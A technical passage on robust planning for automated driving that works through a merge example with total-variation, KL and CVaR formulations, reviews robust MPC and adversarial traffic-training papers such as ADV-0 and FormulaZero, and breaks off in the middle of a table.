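For a total variation radius δ, the worst model is easy to find by hand. The adversary takes δ of probability from the cheapest outcome, yielding, and gives it to the most expensive, closing the gap. For GO each unit of probability moved adds 1000 − 0 to the cost, and for CREEP it adds 100 − 2. The worst-case expected costs are

- GO: 1.49 + 1000δ
- CREEP: 2.196 + 98δ
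- WAIT: 5

GO and CREEP are equal at δ = 0.706/902, or about 0.0008. CREEP and WAIT are equal at δ = 2.804/98, or about 0.029. The policy goes when δ is below the first value, creeps when it is between the two, and waits when it is above the second. Unlike the minimax choice, this choice depends on how well the designer knows the probabilities.

A standard bound connects the radius to the amount of data. Total variation equals the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any group of outcomes. Three outcomes form six groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all three. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a group's frequency in n independent merges falls more than δ below its true probability is at most exp(−2nδ²). Adding up the six groups, the chance that the true model lies outside the set is at most 6 exp(−2nδ²). Setting this to 5% gives

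δ = √( ln(120) / 2n )

The table shows the result, assuming that the observed frequencies match the nominal model.

| Radius δ | Merges needed | GO | CREEP | WAIT | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 960 | 51.49 | 7.10 | 5 | WAIT |
| 0.01 | 24,000 | 11.49 | 3.18 | 5 | CREEP |
| 0.001 | 2.4 million | 2.49 | 2.29 | 5 | CREEP |
| 0.0005 | 9.6 million | 1.99 | 2.25 | 5 | GO |

The policy needs about 2,900 observed merges before it will creep and about 3.9 million before it will go. The required number grows only logarithmically as the accepted chance of error shrinks, so reducing that chance from 5% to one in a million raises the two figures to only about 9,500 and 12.7 million.

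The choice of distance accounts for much of the 3.9 million. Hoeffding's inequality allows every frequency to be as noisy as that of heads in fair coin tosses, but the frequency of a one-in-a-thousand event is far less noisy. If a log of 10,000 merges contained 10 gap-closing drivers, an exact binomial calculation would put the 95% upper limit on their probability at about 0.0017, already below the 0.0018 at which the preferred action changes. A KL or χ² set can reflect this lower noise because its radius depends on relative changes. However, as described above, neither formula in the table allows for a hazard with an estimated probability of zero.

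### A new worst case at every step

An encounter lasts many steps, so the designer must also decide whether the adversary has to use the same model throughout. An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary can choose a model independently at each step and in each traffic state.

Suppose another driver speeds up with the same unknown probability q at each of two steps, and the designer is confident that q lies between 0.2 and 0.4. At the first step, the policy's car loses 10 if the driver speeds up. By the second step, the car has committed to slipping in behind, so it loses 10 if the driver does not speed up. The expected loss for any fixed q is 10q + 10(1 − q) = 10. A rectangular set allows q to be 0.4 at the first step and 0.2 at the second, which raises the worst expected loss to 4 + 8 = 12. A policy trained on the rectangular set would therefore choose an alternative with a guaranteed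 loss of 11, even though that alternative is worse for every constant q.

Rectangularity makes policies more cautious because the worst-case driver can be hurried or relaxed at each moment, whichever is worse for the policy's car. Real drivers also change from moment to moment, and a glance at a phone can make an attentive driver inattentive for two seconds, but those glances aren't timed to when the policy's car is most exposed.

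Designers accept the extra caution of a rectangular set mainly because it makes the problem solvable. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the usual recursion, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. With a rectangular set, an algorithm can replace that average with the worst average in the set and work through the states one at a time. If q has to stay the same across steps, the worst q for the second step depends on what happened at the first, so the algorithm can no longer solve the steps separately. Varying the mix of driver types is one way to keep each driver consistent, but it makes the calculation harder.

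### Counting how a driver changes mode

Much of the work on setting the radius from driving data comes from control engineering, where the policy is usually a planner. In model predictive control, the planner chooses a sequence of actions for the next few steps, carries out the first and then plans again. *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (Schuurmans, Katriniok and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a car following another car. The lead driver switches among four modes, each with its own rate of acceleration or braking. The modes form a Markov chain, so the probability of the next mode depends only on the present one.

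The planner counts how often the lead car has moved from mode j to each of the M modes and uses the frequencies as its nominal model. The radius after nⱼ observed transitions out of mode j is

rⱼ = √( 2 ln(1/β) / nⱼ ) + √( 2(M − 1) / πnⱼ ) + 4 M^(1/2) (M − 1)^(1/4) / nⱼ^(3/4)

where β is the accepted chance that the set misses the true probabilities. The distance is L1, which is twice the total variation. Applied to the merge example, this formula would require about 6,200 merges for CREEP and 5.7 million for GO. It is somewhat looser than the bound used above.

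With four modes and β = 0.05, the radius stays at or above 2 until the data include about 20 transitions out of a given mode. Two distributions can be at most 2 apart in L1 distance, so until then the set contains every distribution. The experiments by Schuurmans and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared their distributionally robust planner with a stochastic planner, which treats the estimated frequencies as exact, and a robust planner, which allows every distribution. In 100 simulated runs of 50 steps with no earlier data, the distributionally robust planner was indistinguishable from the fully robust one. With 5,000 observations collected beforehand, its costs were close to those of the stochastic planner.

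A second experiment made the lead car brake hard once in each of 100 runs. The true probability of entering the hard-braking mode was 0.001 or 0.01 per step, depending on the previous mode. With minimal earlier data, the stochastic planner failed to find a plan that met its constraints in 38% of runs, though these failures did not necessarily lead to crashes. It needed 5,000 observations to eliminate them, while the other two planners never failed. The stochastic planner probably failed because a transition that never appears in a small sample has an estimated probability of zero, so the planner did not account for it.

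The uncertainty set only partly explains the perfect record. Schuurmans and colleagues also made their planner satisfy its constraints along every possible sequence of modes, however improbable, and end each plan in a state from which it could stay safe whatever the lead driver did. That protection comes from a known limit on how hard the lead car can brake, and the fully robust planner has it too. The uncertainty set lets the planner perform better on its objective as data accumulate, without giving up that protection.

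The proof that the planner never gets stuck requires each new set to lie inside the previous one, and the algorithm skips any update that breaks this rule. The set can therefore shrink but never grow, even if the lead driver becomes drowsy an hour into the trip.

Schuurmans and Patrinos (2020), in *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control of Markovian Switching Systems*, work out how to divide the tolerated risk. If the designer accepts a probability α of violating a constraint, and the set itself misses the truth with probability β, the planner must hold the violation probability under the worst model to

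(α − β) / (1 − β)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this is about 0.053. β must be smaller than α, so a designer who wants a one-in-a-million chance of violation cannot use a 95% confidence set. *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems* (2021), by the same two researchers, develops the approach further for systems that switch between modes with unknown probabilities.

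Schuurmans, Katriniok and colleagues (2023) applied the method to highway driving in *Safe, Learning-Based MPC for Highway Driving under Lane-Change Uncertainty*. Here the mode is the lane another driver wants to be in. The planner starts with a large uncertainty set and shrinks it as it observes that vehicle, so it becomes less cautious without relying on estimates from a few observations. This suits a long stretch behind the same car better than a merge, where the two vehicles may share the road for five seconds and few drivers change lanes often enough in that time to give much evidence about their habits.

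### Drivers who react to the car

In a Markov chain of this kind, the other driver's next maneuver depends on their last one but not on what the policy's car is doing, so edging forward during a merge cannot make anyone more likely to yield. *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (2022) lets the probabilities depend on the traffic state and estimates that dependence while driving.

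Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, put an uncertainty set around such a model. They learn p̂(y | x), the probability of decision y in traffic state x, from n recorded pairs of states and decisions. Learning theory supplies a limit on how much worse the learned model predicts decisions than the true one would. When prediction error is measured by cross-entropy (the average of −ln of the probability given to what happened), this excess error equals the KL divergence between the true model and the learned one, averaged over traffic states. For the simple model in their experiment, the limit is

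r = (BR / √n) × ( 2 + √(2 ln(2/β)) )

where B limits the size of the state x and R limits the size of the model's parameters. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − β.

This radius shrinks as 1/√n, but it applies to the average over states, and a planner needs a set for its current state. Börve and colleagues use Markov's inequality to get one. If the average divergence is at most r, the divergence can exceed √r in at most a fraction √r of states. They therefore use √r as the radius in each state. It shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

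In a road-crossing test, an automated car and a human driver both start 15 meters from the crossing at 20 kilometers an hour. The human brakes or drives on with probabilities that depend on how soon each car would reach it. The planner fixes its actions for all six one-second steps in advance. A new worst case is chosen at every branching point, so the uncertainty set is rectangular.

| | Fully robust | Set from 10³ samples | From 10⁶ | From 10⁹ | True probabilities known |
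|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 188.55 | 45.32 | 30.50 | 24.36 | 18.85 |
| Car crosses first | 1.71% | 50.00% | 50.31% | 55.90% | 58.76% |
| Safety distance violated | 0% | about 0% | 0.12% | 1.22% | 2.92% |

Every planner stayed well below the accepted violation rate of 10%. With a thousand samples, the cost was three quarters lower than the fully robust planner's, but with a billion it was still 29% above the lowest achievable cost.

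At small n, the guarantee is much weaker than the results. In the experiment BR is 18. With β = 0.05 and a thousand samples, r is about 2.7, so a bound of the form 1 − √r is negative and guarantees nothing. No other value of β makes it positive. With a million samples, the theorem gives a probability of at least 67% that the set contains the true probabilities in a randomly drawn state. With a billion, this lower bound rises to about 90%. Börve and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is slow and suggest that their bounds may be too conservative.

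The small performance loss at a thousand samples is probably due more to the KL divergence than to the data. At a KL radius of 1, an adversary can make a decision certain only if the nominal model already gives it a probability of at least 37%. Rare decisions therefore stay fairly rare even in a very large set, whereas the fully robust planner has to prepare for all of them.

Averaging over states also means that the fraction √r of states in which the set may fail could include the most dangerous ones. Near misses are rare in any log, so a model can be badly wrong about them while its average error stays small. A new policy also changes which traffic states occur. If it edges into gaps that the recorded drivers would not have entered, it will spend more time in states where the learned model had the least training data, and a guarantee for states drawn from the log no longer applies.

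### The true driver and the independent sample

Both methods assume that the true driver belongs to the family of models being fitted. For Schuurmans and colleagues, that family is every Markov chain on the chosen modes. Börve and colleagues allow richer families, but their experiment satisfies the assumption by construction. The simulated human makes decisions with the same kind of formula that the learner is fitting, and the limit R on the size of the learner's parameters is √18, which is exactly the size of the true parameters. How the human driver responds after each decision, such as how hard they brake, is also known in advance.

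The model class may not contain the drivers' true behavior. For example, a model that uses only distances and speeds cannot represent a driver whose decision to yield depends on whether a passenger is talking. In that case, the radius of the uncertainty set still shrinks as data accumulate, but its center converges to the best-fitting wrong model. With enough data, the set excludes the true behavior even at a high stated confidence level.

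The other assumption is that the samples are independent. Schuurmans and colleagues get independence from the Markov chain, in which each departure from a given mode is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Börve and colleagues (2025) collect their data in advance, from people interacting with another vehicle in one kind of scenario, so that the planner's own learning does not influence the samples. Neither approach accounts for repeated observations of the same people. Suppose the 2,900 merges needed for CREEP came from 100 drivers with 29 merges each, and the correlation between two merges by the same driver was 0.3. By the usual formula for clustered samples, they would carry about as much information as 310 independent merges. The radius would then be about 0.09 instead of 0.029, so the policy should wait.

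For data that break the Markov assumption, Schuurmans and colleagues (2020) suggest setting the radius by bootstrapping, which refits the model on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies, or by cross-validation, which tests it on held-out data. Resampling whole drivers or whole cities would keep the correlated merges together. Comparing groups also gives a lower limit on the radius that no amount of data removes. If drivers in two cities differ by 0.03 in total variation, a model fitted to equal numbers from each is at least 0.015 from one of them. A car meant for both cities needs a radius of at least 0.015, which under total variation rules out GO.

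## Training and planning against the worst distribution in the set

The training program must find the worst model in the uncertainty set and repeat the search whenever the policy changes. When KL divergence defines the set, this search has an exact solution. The worst model keeps the behaviors in the nominal model but multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss that behavior causes the policy's car.

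### Exponential reweighting

The solution is simplest when the designer charges the adversary for departing from the nominal model instead of setting a limit. Let cᵢ be the cost to the policy's car when the other driver chooses behavior i. The adversary picks the probabilities p that maximize

E_p[c] − τ KL(p, p̂)

where KL(p, p̂) is the divergence of p from the nominal model p̂, and the temperature τ is the price of each unit of divergence. The solution is

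pᵢ* = p̂ᵢ exp(cᵢ / τ) / Z, with Z = Σ p̂ⱼ exp(cⱼ / τ)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, take logarithms, which gives cᵢ = τ ln(pᵢ* / p̂ᵢ) + τ ln Z. Substituting this into the adversary's objective turns it into

τ ln Z − τ KL(p, p*)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore does best by choosing p*, and the policy's robust cost is τ ln Z.

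In the merge example at temperature 200, the factor is exp(5), or about 148, for a crash with a cost of 1000 and about 1.05 for a cost of 10.

| Action | Chance of a closed gap in the worst model | Expected cost in that model | KL divergence | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 0.129 | 129.5 | 0.508 | 27.9 |
| CREEP | 0.0016 | 2.26 | 0.0002 | 2.2 |
| WAIT | 0.001 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The robust cost is the expected cost in the worst model minus the divergence times the temperature, which is 200 here. CREEP has the lowest robust cost. The policy would choose GO at temperatures above about 1,000, where the penalty on divergence lets the adversary change almost nothing, and WAIT at temperatures below about 19.

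Temperature has the same units as cost, so a value that suits one reward function may be far too harsh or too mild for another. Temperature also determines how rare a hazard can be and still affect the policy. If the nominal chance of a closed gap were one in a million, the same factor of 148 would raise it to only 0.015%. The designer would have to lower the temperature to about 84 for the adversary to raise that chance to 13% again.

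The robust cost also comes with a guarantee. No model can give the adversary more than the maximum, so for every p

E_p[c] ≤ robust cost + τ KL(p, p̂)

Suppose one driver in a hundred closes the gap, instead of one in a thousand, and correspondingly fewer yield. The divergence is then about 0.014, so CREEP's expected cost is at most 2.2 + 200 × 0.014, or about 5.0, and its actual value is 3.1. The designer does not have to know in advance how wrong the nominal model is, because the guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows.

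### Setting a limit instead of a price

If the designer sets a radius δ instead of a temperature, the worst expected cost is

min over τ > 0 of [ τδ + τ ln Z ]

The program searches for the temperature at which the worst model lies exactly δ away from the nominal one. Each action then has its own temperature, which can change the policy's choice. With the temperature fixed at 200 for every action, the adversary departs from the nominal model by 0.51 against GO and hardly at all against CREEP, where a departure would gain it little. With a radius of 0.51 for every action, it would depart by 0.51 against CREEP as well. This would raise the chance of a closed gap to about 0.13 and the expected cost of CREEP to about 15, and the policy would wait.

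The temperature found by this search is also the rate at which the worst cost rises with the radius. For GO at a radius of 0.51, enlarging the radius by 0.01 adds about 2 to the worst cost. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, use this rate to enlarge the radius during training. A large radius from the start can make every action look hopeless to an untrained policy, so their method begins with a small one and repeatedly applies the update

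δ_new = δ + λ [ 2α(δ_target − δ) − τ̄ γ/(1 − γ) ]

Here λ is a step size, α sets how strongly the radius is pulled toward the designer's target, γ is the discount factor and τ̄ is the average temperature. The last term limits the radius when robustness greatly reduces performance. As the policy becomes less sensitive to changes in the model, the temperature falls and the radius grows.

The radius stops changing when the two terms balance, at a distance of τ̄γ / (2α(1 − γ)) below the target. A designer who needs the policy to withstand a particular radius should therefore check the radius that training reached. Satheesh and colleagues prove convergence with an error term of the same kind, which further training removes only if the temperature also falls.

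The tests used four simulated walking and running robots, not cars, with noisy sensors, random actions and altered physics. The method's average return under these disturbances was 24.1% higher than that of the alternatives. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, a large fixed radius did worse than ordinary training on every disturbance for two of the robots. On the one-legged Hopper with 10% random actions, the return was 790 with ordinary PPO, 353 with the fixed radius and 963 with the growing radius.

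The uncertainty set may not have produced these gains. The standard versions of these simulators are deterministic, and a KL set around a deterministic model contains only that model. Unless the experiments added noise to the nominal simulator, the extra robustness must have come from how the program estimates the formula from samples. A designer who puts a KL set around replayed driving logs would face the same problem, because each car in a replay has only one possible future.

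### A library of opponents

A policy can also plan against the worst distribution at each step while it drives. *FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) is an early example, for two-car races between one-tenth-scale vehicles. Only one car can win a race, so the usual objection to treating other drivers as opponents is weak here. The method still assumes that the opponent wants a fast lap rather than a crash.

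It works in four steps:

1. Before the race, simulated cars with different driving styles race against copies of themselves. The program searches for styles that are both fast and varied, keeps 160 of them, and selects ten that differ strongly from one another as a library of opponents.
2. At the start of the race, the car gives each of the ten the same probability of describing its rival. These probabilities are its belief, which serves as the nominal model.
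3. At each planning step, the car draws eight opponents from its belief, with repeats allowed, and computes the cost of each candidate path against them. An adversary reweights the eight within a χ² limit, and the car takes the path with the lowest worst-case cost.
4. The car compares its rival's recent movements with what the sampled opponents would probably have done, and shifts its belief toward those that match.

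The sampling in the third step keeps planning within about a tenth of a second on the car's own computer. If qₖ is the weight the adversary gives to the k-th sample, the limit is

8 Σ qₖ² − 1 ≤ ρ

At ρ = 0.008, the smallest value tested, the adversary can raise the weight of one sample from 0.125 to only about 0.155, so planning is nearly ordinary. At ρ = 1.6, it can raise the weight to 0.54. The left side of the constraint can never exceed 7, so at ρ = 8, the largest value tested, the constraint has no effect and the car plans for the worst of the eight sampled opponents, which is minimax over the sample.

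Sinha and colleagues simulated 400 races at each setting. They recorded how often the cars were less than half a second from a collision at their current speeds, and how often their car won.

| Limit ρ | Readings under half a second | Win rate, fixed belief | Win rate, updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 7.86% | 0.593 | 0.588 |
| 0.2 | 6.46% | 0.593 | 0.600 |
| 1.6 | 4.75% | 0.538 | 0.588 |
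| 3.2 | 5.41% | 0.503 | 0.573 |
| 6 | 5.50% | 0.513 | 0.593 |
| 8 | 5.76% | 0.498 | 0.590 |

Some robustness reduced dangerously close approaches, but adding more did not reduce them further. Their rate rose from 4.75% to 5.76%, but this difference is about as large as its uncertainty, so it may be noise. Without updating, robustness lowered the car's win rate by almost ten percentage points. With updating, the win rate returned to where it had been with almost no robustness.

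These results are weaker evidence than they seem that a car can be both safe and fast. The data on close approaches come from races in which the car's belief about its rival stayed fixed, while the recovered win rates come from races in which that belief changed. Sinha and colleagues attribute the recovery to the car becoming more aggressive as it learns about its rival, which may also reduce the safety gain.

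The car becomes more aggressive because its robustness fades as its belief concentrates on one opponent, even though ρ stays the same. By then, most of its eight samples are copies of that opponent, and shifting weight among the copies changes nothing. A designer wants this loss of robustness if the belief is right, but it leaves the car little protection if the belief is wrong.

The car did well against two unfamiliar, human-designed opponents. At the largest limit, updating raised its win rate from 0.483 to 0.717 against one and from 0.572 to 0.739 against the other. Sinha and colleagues suggest that an opponent unlike any in the library keeps the belief spread out, so the car stays cautious when that opponent surprises it, but two opponents are too few to establish this.

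Recognizing a rival took about 15 seconds in simulation and roughly four times as many observations with the real cars. That is reasonable over two laps but too slow for a merge. A road version would also need a different library, because this one contains only fast, competent racers and no distracted drivers.

### ADV-0 as a distributionally robust method

ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, applies exponential reweighting to training. The paper presents it as a zero-sum game with a KL penalty on the adversary for departing from a learned traffic model. This penalty, which plain minimax training lacks, discourages the adversary from choosing unlikely traffic and makes the idealized method distributionally robust. The method can be both a zero-sum game and distributionally robust, because any distributionally robust problem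 is also a game against an adversary that picks the distribution.

The method uses return instead of cost, so the worst distribution is

p*(Y) ∝ p̂(Y) exp(−J(π, Y) / τ)

where Y is the future trajectory of a nearby vehicle and J(π, Y) is the policy's return when that vehicle follows Y. CAT instead gives its chosen candidate a probability of 1. If the nominal probability was 1/32, this is a KL departure of ln 32, or about 3.5, and the departure is larger for less likely candidates. CAT's traffic model influences which trajectory the adversary picks, without limiting how often the policy meets it.

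ADV-0 approximates p* by sampling, because computing it directly would require summing over every possible trajectory to get Z. As in CAT, the traffic model proposes 32 trajectories and the program checks each against the policy's last five paths. ADV-0 uses these checks to estimate the policy's return, Ĵ, for each trajectory, then draws one with probability proportional to exp(−Ĵ/τ). The formula omits the nominal probabilities because likely trajectories should already appear more often among the 32.

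The old paths do not change in response to a new trajectory, so the estimates are imperfect. In a check against 12,800 full simulations, the program identified the most damaging of the 32 candidates 61% of the time. The policy's average return was 29.9 against the candidates the program ranked worst, compared with 27.6 against those that were truly worst. When the program chose candidates by return, the policy failed without a collision in 21% of scenes, compared with 8% when the program looked only for collisions.

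Sampling alone often misses rare behavior. A trajectory with a nominal probability of 0.001 appears in only about 3% of batches of 32. ADV-0 therefore also retrains the traffic model by preference learning, a technique borrowed from language models. It forms pairs of trajectories, labels the one with the lower estimated return as preferred, and trains the model to make that trajectory more likely relative to a frozen copy of the original model. This avoids computing Z, which is the same for both trajectories in a pair and cancels in the comparison. ADV-0 keeps relabeling pairs as the policy improves.

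The practical method departs from the theory in two ways that make the adversary harsher or harder to control. First, the labels record which trajectory is worse but not by how much, so further training can keep widening the gap between their probabilities. The traffic model's drift therefore depends on the number of updates as well as the temperature. Second, the program applies the exponential factor twice. If preference learning worked perfectly, the retrained model would already produce p*, and sampling from its proposals with weights exp(−Ĵ/τ) would give the worst distribution for half the intended temperature.

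In the temperature study, a temperature of 0.1 gave the best policies. Temperatures near zero, at which the adversary always picks the worst candidate, did worse, probably because the adversary overwhelmed the policy early in training. A temperature of 5 also did worse because the adversary didn't find weaknesses consistently.

Whether this result supports a moderate adversary depends on the scale of the returns. ADV-0's reward subtracts 10 for a crash. Unless the program rescales returns before sampling, a temperature of 0.1 makes a candidate that causes a crash exp(100) times as likely as an otherwise equal one, while a temperature of 5 makes it about 7 times as likely. At 0.1 the adversary would then almost always pick the worst candidate or one that nearly ties with it. The result would show that a little variety among the worst candidates helps, and the study would leave most of the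 range between 0.1 and 5 unexplored.

### Crash rates and rare events for ADV-0

The main experiment trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, using five random seeds for each, then tested them in five kinds of traffic: replayed logs, ADV-0's adversary, CAT, another learned adversary called SAGE, and an adversary with hand-written rules.

| Training traffic | Crash rate in ADV-0's traffic | In CAT's traffic | Average over five kinds |
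|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 28.9% | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| ADV-0 without preference learning | 31.7% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| CAT | 33.2% | 31.3% | 27.9% |
| Hand-written adversary | 33.1% | 31.1% | 28.7% |
| Replayed logs | 37.4% | 36.8% | 32.0% |

Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed less in CAT's traffic than policies trained on that traffic, which is better evidence than a win against ADV-0's own adversary. Preference learning accounts for almost half of ADV-0's 3.9-point advantage over CAT. More than half of that contribution comes from one algorithm, TD3, for which preference learning lowered the average crash rate from 31.4% to 25.5%. With GRPO, it lowered the rate only from 23.7% to 23.5%.

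A further test with TD3 supports relabeling the pairs as the policy changes. When the pairs were built only once, from the untrained policy's returns, the final policy crashed in 37.8% of runs, more than the 34.4% for training on replayed logs. An adversary that targets the untrained policy's weaknesses may do little to reduce those that remain later in training.

ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two planners trained to imitate human drivers, from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART. After training with ADV-0, both deviated more from the target speed, which is consistent with more cautious driving.

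Simulated adversaries can only suggest how a policy would handle real rare events. The ADV-0 paper therefore also searched the Waymo logs for scenes with less than 0.4 seconds to a collision at current speeds, two vehicles passing through the same spot within a second of each other, hard braking or jerky motion, or unusual trajectories. The table gives results with surrounding cars that react to the policy.

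| Training traffic | Near misses | Time needing braking harder than 6 m/s² to avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| Hand-written adversary | 74.5% | 48.8% |
| CAT | 83.0% | 44.8% |
| Replayed logs | 89.5% | 69.7% |

These are large differences, and no adversary generated the scenes. But a near miss here means coming dangerously close without colliding, so a policy could lower its near-miss rate by crashing instead, and the comparison does not include crash rates. The shorter time spent needing emergency braking makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The scenes are also more common than the crashes in national statistics, since each of the four categories makes up between 3% and 7% of the logs.

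### What ADV-0's bound guarantees

ADV-0 comes with a theorem connecting performance in adversarial training to performance in real traffic:

J(π, real) ≥ J(π, adversarial) − (√2 γ / (1 − γ)) V_max √KL

V_max is the largest possible return, and KL is the average divergence of the adversary's traffic from the original traffic model. At a discount factor of 0.99, which the paper uses when scoring planned trajectories, the factor √2 γ / (1 − γ) is about 140. The subtracted term then exceeds V_max unless KL is below 1/140², or about 0.00005. Above that threshold, the theorem's lower bound on the return is negative, which is worse than the zero that a parked car earns under ADV-0's reward if nobody hits it.

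A divergence of 0.00005 allows very little adversarial training, since the adversary could raise the chance of a closed gap only from 0.001 to about 0.0013. The ADV-0 paper lists a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps. If this is the divergence in the theorem, the subtracted term is about 73 times the largest possible return.

A smaller discount factor would improve the bound but wouldn't fix the argument behind it. The proof assumes that the original traffic model is equivalent to real traffic. If that were true, the developer could measure the policy's real performance by simulating that model and wouldn't need a bound. The guarantee is also strongest when the adversary changes nothing, so it gives no reason to train against an adversary.

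The inequality for robust costs given earlier would suit ADV-0 better. Applied to whole trajectories, it bounds the policy's expected loss in any traffic by its robust cost plus τ times the divergence of that traffic from the nominal model. The bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ), and it holds even if real traffic differs from the traffic model. But to use it, a developer would need the true robust cost of the finished policy, and an adversary that searches 32 candidates with approximate returns can only estimate that cost.

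### Limiting the number of attackers

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) follows ADV-0, from the same lead researchers, but limits the adversary differently. In its formal game, the adversary controls at most a fixed number of cars, two in the experiments, while the rest drive normally. The game also limits the distance between distributions, but that limit keeps the new planner close to the old one and does not restrict the traffic. The method is therefore closer to minimax training with a cap on the number of dangerous drivers than to training against a KL set around a nominal model.

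Adversarial World Modeling trains the adversary first and then the planner. It starts from a traffic model that builds each vehicle's path from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, and adds a label that sets whether each vehicle drives normally or attacks. The method measures how much one attacker contributes by rerunning the scene with that vehicle driving normally and comparing the planner's scores. Another component predicts whether a second attacker would do additional damage, and the method uses two attackers only when that is likely.

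In the second stage, the adversary stays fixed. The planner trains on scenes with one attacker and scenes with two, with more weight on whichever group makes it perform worse relative to the original planner. This comparison removes the effect of scenes that are hard for both planners. If a driver would hit either planner whatever it did, the new planner does no worse than the original, so the scene does not push it toward pointless caution. Training also penalizes departures from the original planner's behavior in normal traffic, to protect its ordinary driving.

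Nie and colleagues compared the result with the original planner, Plan-R1, on nuPlan and InterPlan, two benchmarks that score driving from 0 to 100. The score rose from 77.45 to 80.05 on nuPlan's hard scenes with replayed traffic, and from 34.89 to 40.70 on InterPlan's long-tail scenes. It hardly changed on random nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, still scored higher on the long-tail scenes, at 45.93.

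Without the penalties for changing normal behavior, the planner scored about the same on the hard scenes, but its score on random scenes with reactive traffic fell from 90.71 to 88.60, below Plan-R1's 90.04. When the planner trained on the average attack instead of giving extra weight to the worse kind, its hard-scene score was 76.80, slightly below its starting score.

When the researchers used the adversary as traffic for seven planners, the average score fell from 70.24 to 67.46. Most of the loss came from slower progress and smaller safety margins. Two of the planners had slightly better collision scores, presumably because they slowed down. An adversary that mostly delays cars may be realistic, but it gives planners limited practice in avoiding crashes.

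The two-stage design keeps the adversary fixed, although one of ADV-0's main arguments is that a fixed adversary falls behind as the policy improves. In the new experiments, training both sides in alternation took 2.35 times as much computation, failed in one of three runs and reached a hard-scene score of 78.30. Training against the fixed adversary gave better results with less computation. But that adversary had learned its attacks against the old planner, so the experiment does not show how well the new planner would handle a newly trained adversary.

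## Optimizing the worst few percent of outcomes

An uncertainty set protects a policy against errors in the traffic model, but GO can still end in a crash even when the model is right. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable can keep the model's probabilities and change how the objective combines the outcomes. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average at a tail level of α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

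### From value-at-risk to CVaR

The value-at-risk at tail level α is the lowest cost that outcomes exceed with probability at most α. GO has zero cost in 95% of merges, so its value-at-risk at α = 0.2 is 0. It would still be 0 if a crash had a cost of a million instead of 1000, because value-at-risk depends only on where the tail begins. Minimizing value-at-risk would select GO, since the value is 2 for CREEP and 5 for WAIT. CVaR averages the costs in the tail, so it also depends on the cost of a crash.

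Driving papers often define CVaR as the average cost among outcomes at or beyond the value-at-risk. That definition is correct for continuous distributions, but it fails in the merge example, where every outcome of CREEP costs at least the value-at-risk of 2, so the average would cover the whole distribution. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* explains that CVaR is, in general, a weighted average of the value-at-risk and the losses beyond it. For CREEP at α = 0.2, the tail contains the 5% of merges in which the other driver does not yield, with an average cost of 5.92, and another 15% at a cost of 2. The CVaR is therefore (0.05 × 5.92 + 0.15 × 2) / 0.2 = 2.98. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, stress that discrete distributions matter in practice because most applied models rely on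 scenarios or finite samples.

The same two researchers had already made CVaR practical to optimize. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way to compute value-at-risk and minimize CVaR in one calculation:

CVaR_α(L) = min over v of [ v + (1/α) E[(L − v)₊] ]

L is the cost, v is a threshold, and (L − v)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. The best threshold is the value-at-risk. For CREEP at α = 0.2, a threshold of 2 gives 2 + 0.196/0.2 = 2.98, while thresholds of 0 and 4 give 10.98 and 4.48. The formula spares the program from working out in advance which outcomes belong to the tail. It can adjust the threshold and the policy together, and for any fixed threshold it only has to minimize an ordinary average. (CVaR also equals a worst-case average over a particular uncertainty set.)

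| Tail level α | GO | CREEP | WAIT | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 2.20 | 5 | GO |
| 0.2 | 7.45 | 2.98 | 5 | CREEP |
| 0.05 | 29.8 | 5.92 | 5 | WAIT |
| 0.001 | 1000 | 100 | 5 | WAIT |

GO has the best CVaR only when α is above about 0.65, and WAIT has the best CVaR when α is below about 0.065. Unlike minimax, CVaR depends on how rare a hazard is. If drivers closed the gap once in a billion merges, CREEP would have a CVaR of about 4 at α = 0.05, and the policy would creep.

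### Training on the worst episodes

The most direct training method runs a batch of N simulated episodes, sorts them by cost, keeps only the worst αN, and makes the actions in the costliest of those episodes less likely. Its main weakness, according to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), is that it needs a great many samples. At α = 0.05, it discards 95% of the episodes. Training can also stall if every episode it keeps ends in the same crash penalty, because those episodes don't show which actions avoid a crash, and the algorithm has already discarded the ones in which the policy avoided one.

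Setting α = 0.05 keeps the worst 50 of 1,000 simulated merges. On average, one of those 50 involves a driver who closes the gap, but the number varies from batch to batch. The next table assumes that in each batch one driver closes the gap and the other 49 hold speed.

| Drivers who close the gap | Chance | Estimated CVaR, GO | Estimated CVaR, CREEP | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
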